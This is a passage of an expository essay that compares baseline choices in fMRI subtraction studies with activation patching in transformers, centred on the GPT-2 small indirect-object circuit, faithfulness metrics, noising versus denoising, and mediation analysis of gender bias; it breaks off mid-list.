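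The choice of baseline affects the language maps that doctors make before an operation. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* shows how the map for a word-meaning task changes when tone decisions replace rest as the control. It also reports that language and memory processes can occur in rest periods as short as three seconds, so shortening the breaks does not rule them out. According to *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping*, a passive baseline also does not cancel the task's sensory and motor activity. A map made with a rest baseline can therefore both omit areas that process meaning and include areas unrelated to language.

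### When a memory task seems to switch memory off

The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, is important for forming new memories. In *When zero is not zero*, Stark and Squire (2001) found that this region was substantially more active during rest than during several simple tasks, such as deciding whether a digit is odd or even. Using rest as the baseline therefore reduced, eliminated or reversed the measured response to memory tasks. Suppose activity is 50 during the odd/even task, 54 during a memory task and 56 at rest. The effect of the memory task is then +4 relative to the odd/even task and −2 relative to rest.

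Activity at rest may be useful for memory. *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences* describes a study of 50 young adults who alternated between rest and simple tasks. People whose medial temporal activity fell more during the tasks did better on memory tests outside the scanner, whether the scanner task was judging numbers or detecting a checkerboard. However, a large fall could come from high activity at rest or low activity during the task, and the difference doesn't show which.

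Odd/even decisions are probably a better baseline for memory than rest, but people's brains may still process memories during them, for example by reactivating what they recently studied. Staresina (2013) had people make such decisions for two minutes between studying pairs of pictures and recalling them, then looked for signs that the brain reactivated the pairs during those two minutes and tested whether this predicted later recall.

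The baseline matters less if the researcher compares two memory conditions directly, as in *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs*. With A and B for the two conditions,

(A − baseline) − (B − baseline) = A − B

so the baseline cancels. A trend within one task survives in the same way. Law, Flanery and colleagues found that hippocampal activity rose steadily as people learned new associations. A different baseline would move the whole curve up or down without changing its slope.

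### A positive difference in a region that neither task uses

A direct comparison of two tasks doesn't use the resting baseline, but each task can still suppress activity by a different amount. The regions that are more active at rest than during many kinds of task are now called the default mode network. *Searching for a baseline* (2001) describes their drop in activity during tasks as largely independent of which task people do. Buckner (2011) calls the network's discovery a fortunate accident, which happened because early studies included rest as a control. Researchers at first ignored the network and later treated it as a sign of a flawed experiment.

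Their size does depend on how hard the task is. In *A Parametric Manipulation of Factors Affecting Task-induced Deactivation in Functional Neuroimaging*, researchers made a task harder in three ways, including a faster pace and a greater load on short-term memory. Each increased the fall. (As the PET measurements of glucose use showed, a falling fMRI signal need not mean that neurons are doing less.)

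A hypothetical brain region contributes nothing to following a story or doing mental arithmetic. Its activity is 50 at rest, 47 during the story and 42 during the arithmetic, which suppresses activity more because it is more demanding. Subtracting the arithmetic activity from the story activity gives +5. A researcher who compared only these two tasks would conclude that the region is involved in understanding stories.

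*Explorations of object and location memory using fMRI* reports what looks like a real case. Many places in the brain seemed more active when people remembered locations than when they remembered objects. Compared with the baseline, activity at those places often rose little or not at all during the location task, while it appeared to have fallen during the object task. The researchers removed such places from their results.

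In the invented example, a scan at rest would likewise show that neither task raises activity above the resting level. The researcher would no longer be able to treat the +5 as a simple activation. But two explanations still fit all three measurements:

| Explanation | Rest | Story | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task uses the region, and arithmetic suppresses it more | 50 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 8 = 42 |
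| Both tasks suppress the region equally, but the story also uses it | 50 | 50 − 8 + 5 = 47 | 50 − 8 = 42 |

A region can be less active during a task than at rest and still help with the task. Removing every less active region from a map is cautious, but it may remove some that help.

The researcher could tell the explanations apart by making the two tasks equally demanding. The difference should disappear if it came only from unequal suppression, and remain if the region helps people follow stories. This requires a way to compare the demands of two very different tasks. Equal accuracy is an imperfect guide, since people may work harder to achieve it on one task than the other.

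A third condition can also test whether one region is suppressing another. Suppose region P is more active in one task and region Q in the other. They may have separate functions, or Q may fall because P suppresses it. Jun and Yoo argue that researchers need at least three conditions to rule out suppression. If P suppresses Q and nothing else affects Q, then Q should fall whenever P rises, so a condition in which both rise is evidence against that explanation. The regions may still compete, because a third influence might have raised both.

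### The right temporo-parietal junction

The right temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on the right side of the brain, becomes more active in two seemingly unrelated kinds of experiment. In one, people read stories about a character's beliefs and stories about physical matters, such as an out-of-date photograph, and researchers subtract activity during the physical stories from activity during the belief stories. In the other, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. The cue is correct on "valid" trials and wrong on "invalid" trials. Subtracting activity on valid trials from activity on invalid trials is supposed to isolate the reorienting of attention.

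Maurizio Corbetta, Gordon Shulman and colleagues explain the second result by describing the junction as a "circuit breaker". When it detects something unexpected but relevant, it interrupts the network that was holding attention in place. On this account, the same mechanism later evolved a role in thinking about other people.

Kubit and Jack (2013), in *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, propose that the subtraction combines two effects in neighbouring areas. The supramarginal gyrus, towards the front, becomes active when people detect a target. The angular gyrus, farther back, belongs to the default mode network and helps people think about other minds. Focused attention suppresses it. When the target appears in the wrong place, people have to break their focus, and the angular gyrus returns towards its resting level without contributing anything to the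 task.

| Comparison | Attention account | Suppression account |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid − valid trials | Rise at the junction | Rise in both areas |
| Invalid trials − rest | Above rest, unless the junction starts far below it | Supramarginal gyrus above rest, angular gyrus possibly no higher than rest |
| Invalid trials − rare targets that require no shift of attention | Little difference, since both targets are unexpected | Higher towards the angular gyrus |

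The usual subtraction therefore can't distinguish between the accounts, and comparing with rest helps but doesn't settle the question. Activity below rest would not refute the attention account, because its supporters already accept that focused search suppresses the junction, so the junction's signal could start below rest and stay there. Activity above rest would not refute Kubit and Jack either, because they cite evidence that the default mode network can rebound after strong suppression.

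Kubit and Jack tested the predictions about location by combining published results from 14 papers on reorienting, 12 on rare targets and 12 on other people's beliefs. The strongest response to beliefs was farthest back and the strongest response to rare targets was farthest forward. The strongest response to reorienting lay between them, about a centimetre from each. Adding 20 more papers barely changed this. Two neighbouring responses could blur into a single peak in the middle, particularly since the anatomy of this region varies unusually from person to person. But Kubit and Jack acknowledge that a separate area for reorienting would also produce a peak in the middle.

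They then used resting scans of 396 people to find regions whose activity rises and falls together. The belief site varied with the default mode network and the rare-target site with regions used in demanding tasks, while the reorienting site resembled a mixture of both. This fits their account, although a real area connected to both networks might produce the same pattern.

A weaker point is that activity has to rise in both the angular and supramarginal gyri on invalid trials, although the two are supposed to belong to networks that suppress each other. Kubit and Jack suggest that activity in the angular gyrus may rise only briefly before detection of the target suppresses it again. The puzzle comes from fMRI, which is too slow to separate the rise from the suppression, so the explanation is difficult to check with the same method.

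Other research supports separate areas more clearly than it supports the release of suppression. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, had already used a high-resolution scan to separate the responses to beliefs and to attention. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, scanned people during five tasks and found that one part of the right junction was active in all of them, while other parts were specific to beliefs, rare targets or reorienting. The part specific to reorienting counts against Kubit and Jack's claim that two areas are enough.

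Geng and Vossel (2013), in *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control*, instead argue that the junction updates a person's understanding of the current context, in which case its response would contribute directly to the task. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes the debate as unresolved and cites a meta-analysis by Krall and colleagues, in which the rear part seemed to be specific to thinking about other minds and the front part was involved in both functions. This agrees with Kubit and Jack about the rear but not about the front.

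Maps of where the responses peak cannot show whether activity rises because a region is engaged or because it is released from suppression. An experimenter could test this more directly by varying how hard people have to concentrate before an invalid trial. When people concentrate less, the angular gyrus should start closer to its resting level and have less far to rise, so on Kubit and Jack's account the difference between invalid and valid trials should shrink. That result might also fit the attention account, because a circuit breaker might respond less when there is less attention to interrupt.

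## Minimal-pair prompts and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Brain scans could not settle whether the angular gyrus helps people reorient their attention. Researchers studying a transformer can test a component's role directly, by replacing its output and checking whether the model's answer changes. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

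A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because such a rule exists. They made prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

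They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts, but its average probability was only 49 per cent.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs a counterfactual prompt. Suppose the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

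1. Run the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. The rest of the network computes as usual.

Suppose Mary's logit minus John's is 3.5 in the first run, −3.5 in the second and −2.1 in the third. Then

effect = (−2.1 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 1.4 / 7 = 0.2

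so restoring this one activation recovers a fifth of the difference between the prompts. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads.

An imaging subtraction compares only two runs, so it would count a head as contributing to the task whenever its activation differed between the prompts. The third run addresses Page's objection that activity can accompany a task without contributing to it. If a head's activation differs between the prompts but no later part of the network uses that activation, patching the head leaves the logits unchanged.

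Wang and colleagues mostly put counterfactual activations into the original run and measured how far the logit difference fell, which can give a different result from restoring original activations. Their counterfactual prompts had three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

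They also introduced a variant called path patching. An ordinary patch measures a head's own contribution together with all the changes it causes in later layers. In path patching, the researcher holds the other attention heads at their values from the original run, so a change to one head can reach the logits only directly or through the feed-forward blocks. In effect, she forces pure insertion to hold for the other heads, but she is then measuring a network in which those heads can't respond as they normally would.

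### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. It contains 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

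| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by using the record left by the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
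| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Find the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they find |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the researcher removes the Name Movers |

The evidence is strongest for the Name Movers, which on average give 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads is weaker, and Wang and colleagues list checks they had no time to make.

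The S-Inhibition heads provide a factorial experiment. They could steer the Name Movers away from the name "John", wherever it appears, or away from the place where the first "John" stood, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues made counterfactual prompts that changed the name, the position or both, and patched the output of all four heads into the original run. The average logit differences were:

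| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If the two kinds of information have additive effects, reversing the position should lower the logit difference by the same amount in every row. It lowers it by 4.54, 4.41 and 4.93. The interaction between the first and last rows is therefore about 0.4, small beside the effect of position. Wang and colleagues summarise the table by the formula

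logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for original information and −1 for reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error is 7 per cent of the original logit difference. Position thus matters more than twice as much as the name, and the two contributions nearly sum when the measure is in logits.

To find out how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the original difference, which is its faithfulness score. But they left all the feed-forward blocks in place, and the model can't do the task without them. The score therefore reflects the circuit's 26 heads working together with feed-forward blocks that the study did not explain.

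Faithfulness also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave both with about the same performance. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads that gave the largest gap, and found some for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart. Evidently the whole model could still do much of the task in ways that the circuit couldn't.

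### What both prompts share drops out

Write M(*a*) for the logit difference on the counterfactual prompt when one component has the activation *a*. Let *a*(original) and *a*(counterfactual) be that component's activations on the two prompts. Before normalisation, the patching effect is

M(*a*(original)) − M(*a*(counterfactual))

If a component's two activations are equal, its effect is zero, even if the component is necessary. Likewise, in cognitive subtraction, a brain region can be necessary for naming objects and still not appear when naming objects is compared with naming colours. With a transformer, the researcher can check whether the two activations are equal, whereas Donders had to assume that the shared processes took the same time.

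The logit difference is a second subtraction. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. It may be important, since the model has to produce a name and not a verb, but its effects on "Mary" and "John" cancel in the difference. They consider this an advantage, because such a head doesn't help choose between the two names.

Studying the "indirect-object task" therefore means studying whatever differs between the two prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for circuits, that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". They explain that replacing a name with a random one tests how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

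Wang and colleagues chose three unrelated names because all the original prompts contain a repeated name. If they had replaced a head's output with its average over those prompts, the average would still have included the information that some name was repeated, and heads that detect repetition would have looked less important.

### Two counterfactuals for one sentence

Zhang and Nanda kept the original sentences fixed and compared two ways of changing them. In one, they changed the second "John" to "Mary". In the other, they left the second "John" alone and replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with two random names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". They averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. With the logit difference as the measure, they detected these heads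 from Wang and colleagues' main classes:

| Class | Second "John" becomes "Mary" | "Mary" and first "John" become new names |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Duplicate Token | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A researcher who used only the first counterfactual would conclude that the model mostly works out which name to avoid, while one who used only the second would conclude that it mostly copies names. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first traces the identity or position of the correct name and the second shows where the model processes the names, and they recommend trying several counterfactuals.

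The S-Inhibition heads are probably missing from the second column because the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy, not because the S-Inhibition heads' activations are the same on both prompts. With Alice and Bob in the prompt, no name occurs twice, so the S-Inhibition heads have no earlier "John" to steer the Name Movers away from. Restoring their original output should steer the Name Movers towards the position where "Mary" stood, but that position now holds "Alice", and copying "Alice" doesn't raise Mary's logit above John's. A zero effect can therefore mean either that the component did the same thing on both prompts or that the rest of the network couldn't use the restored output.

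The choice of measure can also hide components. When Zhang and Nanda used the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference, the first counterfactual no longer revealed head 11.10, a Negative Name Mover. Probabilities, unlike logits, cannot fall below zero. The probability of "Mary" was already about 3 per cent on the counterfactual prompt, so a head could lower it by at most about 3 percentage points, which was close to the detection threshold.

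### Before and after the changed word

Each attention head in GPT-2 can use only the current token and earlier ones. The example prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and the second "John" is the tenth. Changing only that token therefore can't affect anything the network computes at the first nine, so the assumption behind subtraction holds by construction at those tokens.

In GPT-2 small, a word can't affect how the network processes the words before it, whereas Külpe's observers could prepare for a harder task. Brain imaging has no equivalent of this constraint. An instruction at the start of a prompt can still have an effect something like preparation, because it may change how the network processes every later word. A researcher who wants the old processing to stay the same should therefore put the difference between the prompts as late as possible.

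The same guarantee can hide a necessary component. The Previous Token heads do their part of the task at "went", the fifth token, just after the first "John". When only the tenth token changes, their activations at "went" are the same on both prompts, so patching them there has exactly zero effect. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the Induction heads depend on them, using the three-name prompts, which already differ at the second token and so guarantee equal activations only at "When". Changing only a late token makes the comparison cleaner, but the comparison can then reveal fewer components.

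Any head at the last five tokens, after the changed token, may receive a different input in the two prompts. Pure insertion is therefore again an assumption at those tokens, and it can fail as it does in the brain.

### When there is no close pair

Linguists call two words such as "pat" and "bat" a minimal pair because they differ in a single sound, and they use the term similarly for sentences. They also point out that close pairs do not exist for every construction. Changing one word can make a singular verb plural, but turning "The dog chased the cat" into a passive sentence with the same meaning requires moving both nouns and adding "was" and "by". If a component responds differently to the two sentences, it may be responding to the passive, the order of the nouns, the extra words or the greater length.

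Prompts of different lengths are hard to compare, because the researcher has to know which token in one corresponds to which in the other. Wang and colleagues used only names that are single tokens. For factual statements, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with the same number of tokens in both prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models handle damaged text, applies patching only to replaced or misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting irrelevant ones changes the number of tokens. Patching results therefore come disproportionately from sentences that happen to have a well-matched counterpart.

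One way to avoid the problem is to add random noise to the key word's embedding instead of using a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping words and got different results. With noise, Duplicate Token head 0.10 seemed to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than one already given, noise and word swaps identified almost entirely different heads.

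Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the process it is meant to remove, because the model's training did not include such inputs. On normal prompts, the Name Movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. When the names were swapped, these heads attended just as selectively, with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the names, at 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' output then recovered only about half of the lost logit difference, whereas after a swap it recovered all of it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair exists.

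A counterfactual prompt can also deliberately differ from the original in two ways. Mueller and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions that the model answers with the letter of the right choice. Suppose the right choice is fourth in the original, labeled D, and second in the counterfactual, labeled Q. The researcher patches a component from the counterfactual into the original. If the component carries the position of the right choice, the model should answer B, the letter of the original's second choice. If it carries the letter, the model should answer Q. Changing only the letter or only the position would not separate these possibilities as directly. In many layers, Mueller and colleagues could change the position and letter information separately.

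### What the 87 per cent depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how far the circuit's faithfulness score depends on experimental choices that might seem minor. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages over many three-name prompts. They had also distinguished between tokens, so a head could belong to the circuit at one word and not at another. Miller and colleagues varied each of these choices. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

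Scores generally rose when Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit and left the heads alone. They generally fell when the replacement came from a single three-name prompt instead of an average, or when the researchers did not distinguish between tokens. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular tokens. The test that best fits this description gave a typical score well above 100 per cent, so the circuit did not match the model on that test either.

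Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second.

- average first, then divide: 2.0 / 2.25 = 89 per cent
- divide first, then average: (75 + 200) / 2 ≈ 138 per cent

Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's and the model's preferences between the two names across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues instead divided for each prompt and then averaged, which gave much higher scores. When the model hardly prefers either name, the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

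It seems that the task must be defined before these results can be read as a failure of either the circuit or the test. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that illustrates this. It had been compiled from a short program, so its true workings were known. For each letter in a string, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections passes on only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing this connection's activation with one from another string changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero removes the positions and the model fails.

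Both results are correct, because whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. When Miller and colleagues matched the definition of the true circuit to the replacement method, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly. They advise setting activations to zero if the indirect-object circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and replacing them with averages if it should include only the choice between names. This is like choosing between rest and tone decisions as a baseline, except that a researcher can try each baseline on the same model in an afternoon.

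### When both names occur twice

The rule of discarding the repeated name fails if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The model then preferred "John" on 23 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the second mention of Mary was responsible, not the added length. This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting repetition, but the rule doesn't explain why the model was still right about three times in four.

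Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. In one version they inserted "Mary was happy", and in another they added a further sentence about her, so that "Mary" occurred three times. The logit differences were:

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
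|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain, with faithfulness scores of 129 and 259 per cent. The aim is to match the model, so a score above 100 per cent is no better than one equally far below it.

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the test. In the original circuit, only the second "John" is connected to the Duplicate Token heads, because "John" was the only repeated name in the prompts that Wang and colleagues used. The test replaces every other connection with an average. On the new prompts, it therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit almost certainly avoids "John". In the whole model, by contrast, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second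 "Mary" and the second "John".

They then added the missing connections from the repeated "Mary" to the circuit's original 110, 10 for the first version and 20 for the second. The new circuits used the same 26 heads and recovered 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference. A search through all the model's heads found no important new ones. This is good evidence that the heads do similar work on prompts outside the set Wang and colleagues used to find them.

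The simple rule still fails. When both names were repeated, the model did better if "Mary" came first in the sentence, apparently because head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The original prompts never repeated both names, so they could not have shown that which name came first affects the choice between two repeated names.

### The circuit in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the indirect-object task had become a standard test for methods that look for circuits automatically. Mueller and colleagues included it in MIB with three other tasks and five models, including one that they trained to contain a known circuit. They define faithfulness as

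(circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. A method has to propose circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. One of the two scores, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over the whole range of sizes, so lower is better.

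On GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, where lower is better. A fast approximation to patching scored 0.29 when it used average activations to find circuits and 0.03 when it used counterfactual prompts. Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual prompts to score all the circuits, and they say they expected the advantage for this reason. The comparison therefore mainly confirms Miller and colleagues' point that the best circuit depends on how one tests it.

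Large circuits dominate the score because circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the connections make up half of the range. A method could fail completely on circuits with less than 3 per cent of the connections, match the model perfectly on all larger ones, and still score 0.03. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a method does on very small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand.

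Patching every connection separately, without an approximation, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion parameters. The best approximation scored 0.01 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the slower, exact method, which may explain the gap. They also note that this method measures the effect of replacing one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Relying on it therefore again assumes additivity, in this case of the effects of connections.

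MIB's counterfactual prompt also differs from the one that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit. It replaces only the second "John" with a third name, so the model's activations before that word can't change. The Previous Token heads therefore produce the same output at "went" on both prompts, and a circuit can leave that output out without lowering its score. A method might score well on MIB with a circuit that lacks a step Wang and colleagues considered necessary, and both results could be right for their own version of the task.

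In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also re-examined the S-Inhibition heads. When they assigned whole heads to carry either the position or the name, the best arrangement gave the position to 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to 8.10. They matched the model more closely when they looked for patterns within the heads' combined output. They conclude that position and name information can be separated, although the remaining error was about 1.5 logits, large compared with the original logit difference of about 3.5. Wang and colleagues' formula described averages over many prompts, so it could fit those averages well and still predict individual prompts badly.

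*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to examine GPT-2 small on prompts it gets wrong as well as those it gets right, and reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. Mueller and colleagues report 92 per cent, and Wang and colleagues report 99.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues' figure is higher than Mueller and colleagues' partly because they checked only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John", while Mueller and colleagues required "Mary" to score higher than every other token.

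There is less evidence that the circuit describes larger models. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names. Mueller and colleagues tested the S-Inhibition heads only in GPT-2 small and left it to others to find corresponding heads in newer models.

The circuit is now so well known that it is less useful for testing AI systems that carry out interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by the language model GPT-5, which covers the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition heads and the earlier heads that feed them. GPT-5 also cites the published work, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. If a system can recall the answer, its success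 at finding this circuit is weak evidence that it could find an unknown one.

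## Patching a component in and patching it out: when the two effects differ

A researcher can patch a component in either direction. In denoising, she copies its original activation into the counterfactual run and measures how far the logit difference rises. In noising, she copies its counterfactual activation into the original run and measures how far the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues mostly used noising to find the indirect-object circuit. The two effects often differ widely, even though both measure the difference that one component makes.

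Let one factor be the prompt and the other the component's activation, with 1 for the original version of each and 0 for the counterfactual. The first subscript of Y gives the prompt, the second gives the activation, and Y is the logit difference. Here are some invented values:

| | Counterfactual activation | Original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt | Y00 = 0 | Y01 = 1 |
| Original prompt | Y10 = 3.8 | Y11 = 4 |

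Y00 and Y11 come from ordinary runs, and Y01 and Y10 from patched ones. The effects are

- denoising: Y01 − Y00 = 1 − 0 = 1
- noising: Y11 − Y10 = 4 − 3.8 = 0.2
- noising − denoising: Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

The last line is the interaction between the prompt and the component's activation. If pure insertion and additivity both held, it would be zero, because the component would contribute the same amount whatever the rest of the network was doing. The two prompts differ by 4 in total, and the component accounts for a quarter of that when measured by denoising but a twentieth when measured by noising.

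The interaction is negative here because something else in the network can supply most of what the component supplies. That other source works in the original run, so removing the component has an effect of only 0.2, but it doesn't work in the counterfactual run, so restoring the component there has the full effect of 1.

If the component is useless without some other part of the network, the interaction is positive. Suppose Y10 is 1 and Y01 is 0.2, while the other two values stay the same. Removing the component from the original run now lowers Y by 3. Restoring it to the counterfactual run raises Y by only 0.2, because the part it needs still has its counterfactual activation.

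Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare these two cases to logic gates. An OR gate is on if at least one of its inputs is on, and an AND gate only if both are. Suppose the original prompt turns both inputs on and the counterfactual prompt turns both off. Patching one input then changes the gate's output by these amounts:

| Gate | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
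|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising misses both inputs of the OR gate, and denoising misses both inputs of the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

They also give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't bring back "Peace", but the neuron's original activation already reflects both words, so restoring it is enough to recover "Prize".

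Noising and denoising this neuron have the same effect, so its interaction is zero even though the neuron depends completely on the head. A zero interaction therefore shows that a component's output has the same effect on the logits whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing, not that the component works independently of earlier ones.

### Direct and indirect effects in a study of gender bias

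In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the same arithmetic, taken from medical statistics, to language models. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Mediation analysis divides the drug's total effect on the illness into an indirect effect, which passes through the aspirin, and a direct effect, which does not. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a component of the model as the aspirin.

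They studied gender stereotypes in several sizes of GPT-2. In one example, the model completed "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 per cent of the time and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

For attention heads they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probability of "was screaming", which would make "she" the farmer, with that of "was caring", which would make her the nurse. Then they changed "she" to "he". For each head they calculated

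- the total effect: change the pronoun and let the whole network respond
- the direct effect: change the pronoun, but keep the head's attention weights as they were with "she"
- the indirect effect: keep "she", but give the head the attention weights it has with "he"

Let 0 now stand for "she" and 1 for "he", with the prompt again first and the head second. Then

- total = (Y11 − Y00) / Y00
- direct = (Y10 − Y00) / Y00
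- indirect = (Y01 − Y00) / Y00
- total − direct − indirect = (Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00) / Y00

The difference between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects is therefore the interaction, as a proportion of the starting value. The two effects can also sum to more than the total. In the first invented table, they are 3.8 and 1 before dividing by the starting value, which sum to 4.8, while the total is 4.

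For the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is so non-linear. They compared the two patching effects, Y11 − Y10 and Y01 − Y00, for every head on every sentence. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the effects agreed well on average. But the line explained only 78 per cent of the variation, so the two effects could differ for a particular head on a particular sentence.

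### Why the interaction is sometimes small

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, attribute this near-agreement to the choice of prompts. They prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities:

- how much the component's output differs between the prompts
- how much everything else in the residual stream at that layer differs
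- how sharply the later network's response curves between the four runs

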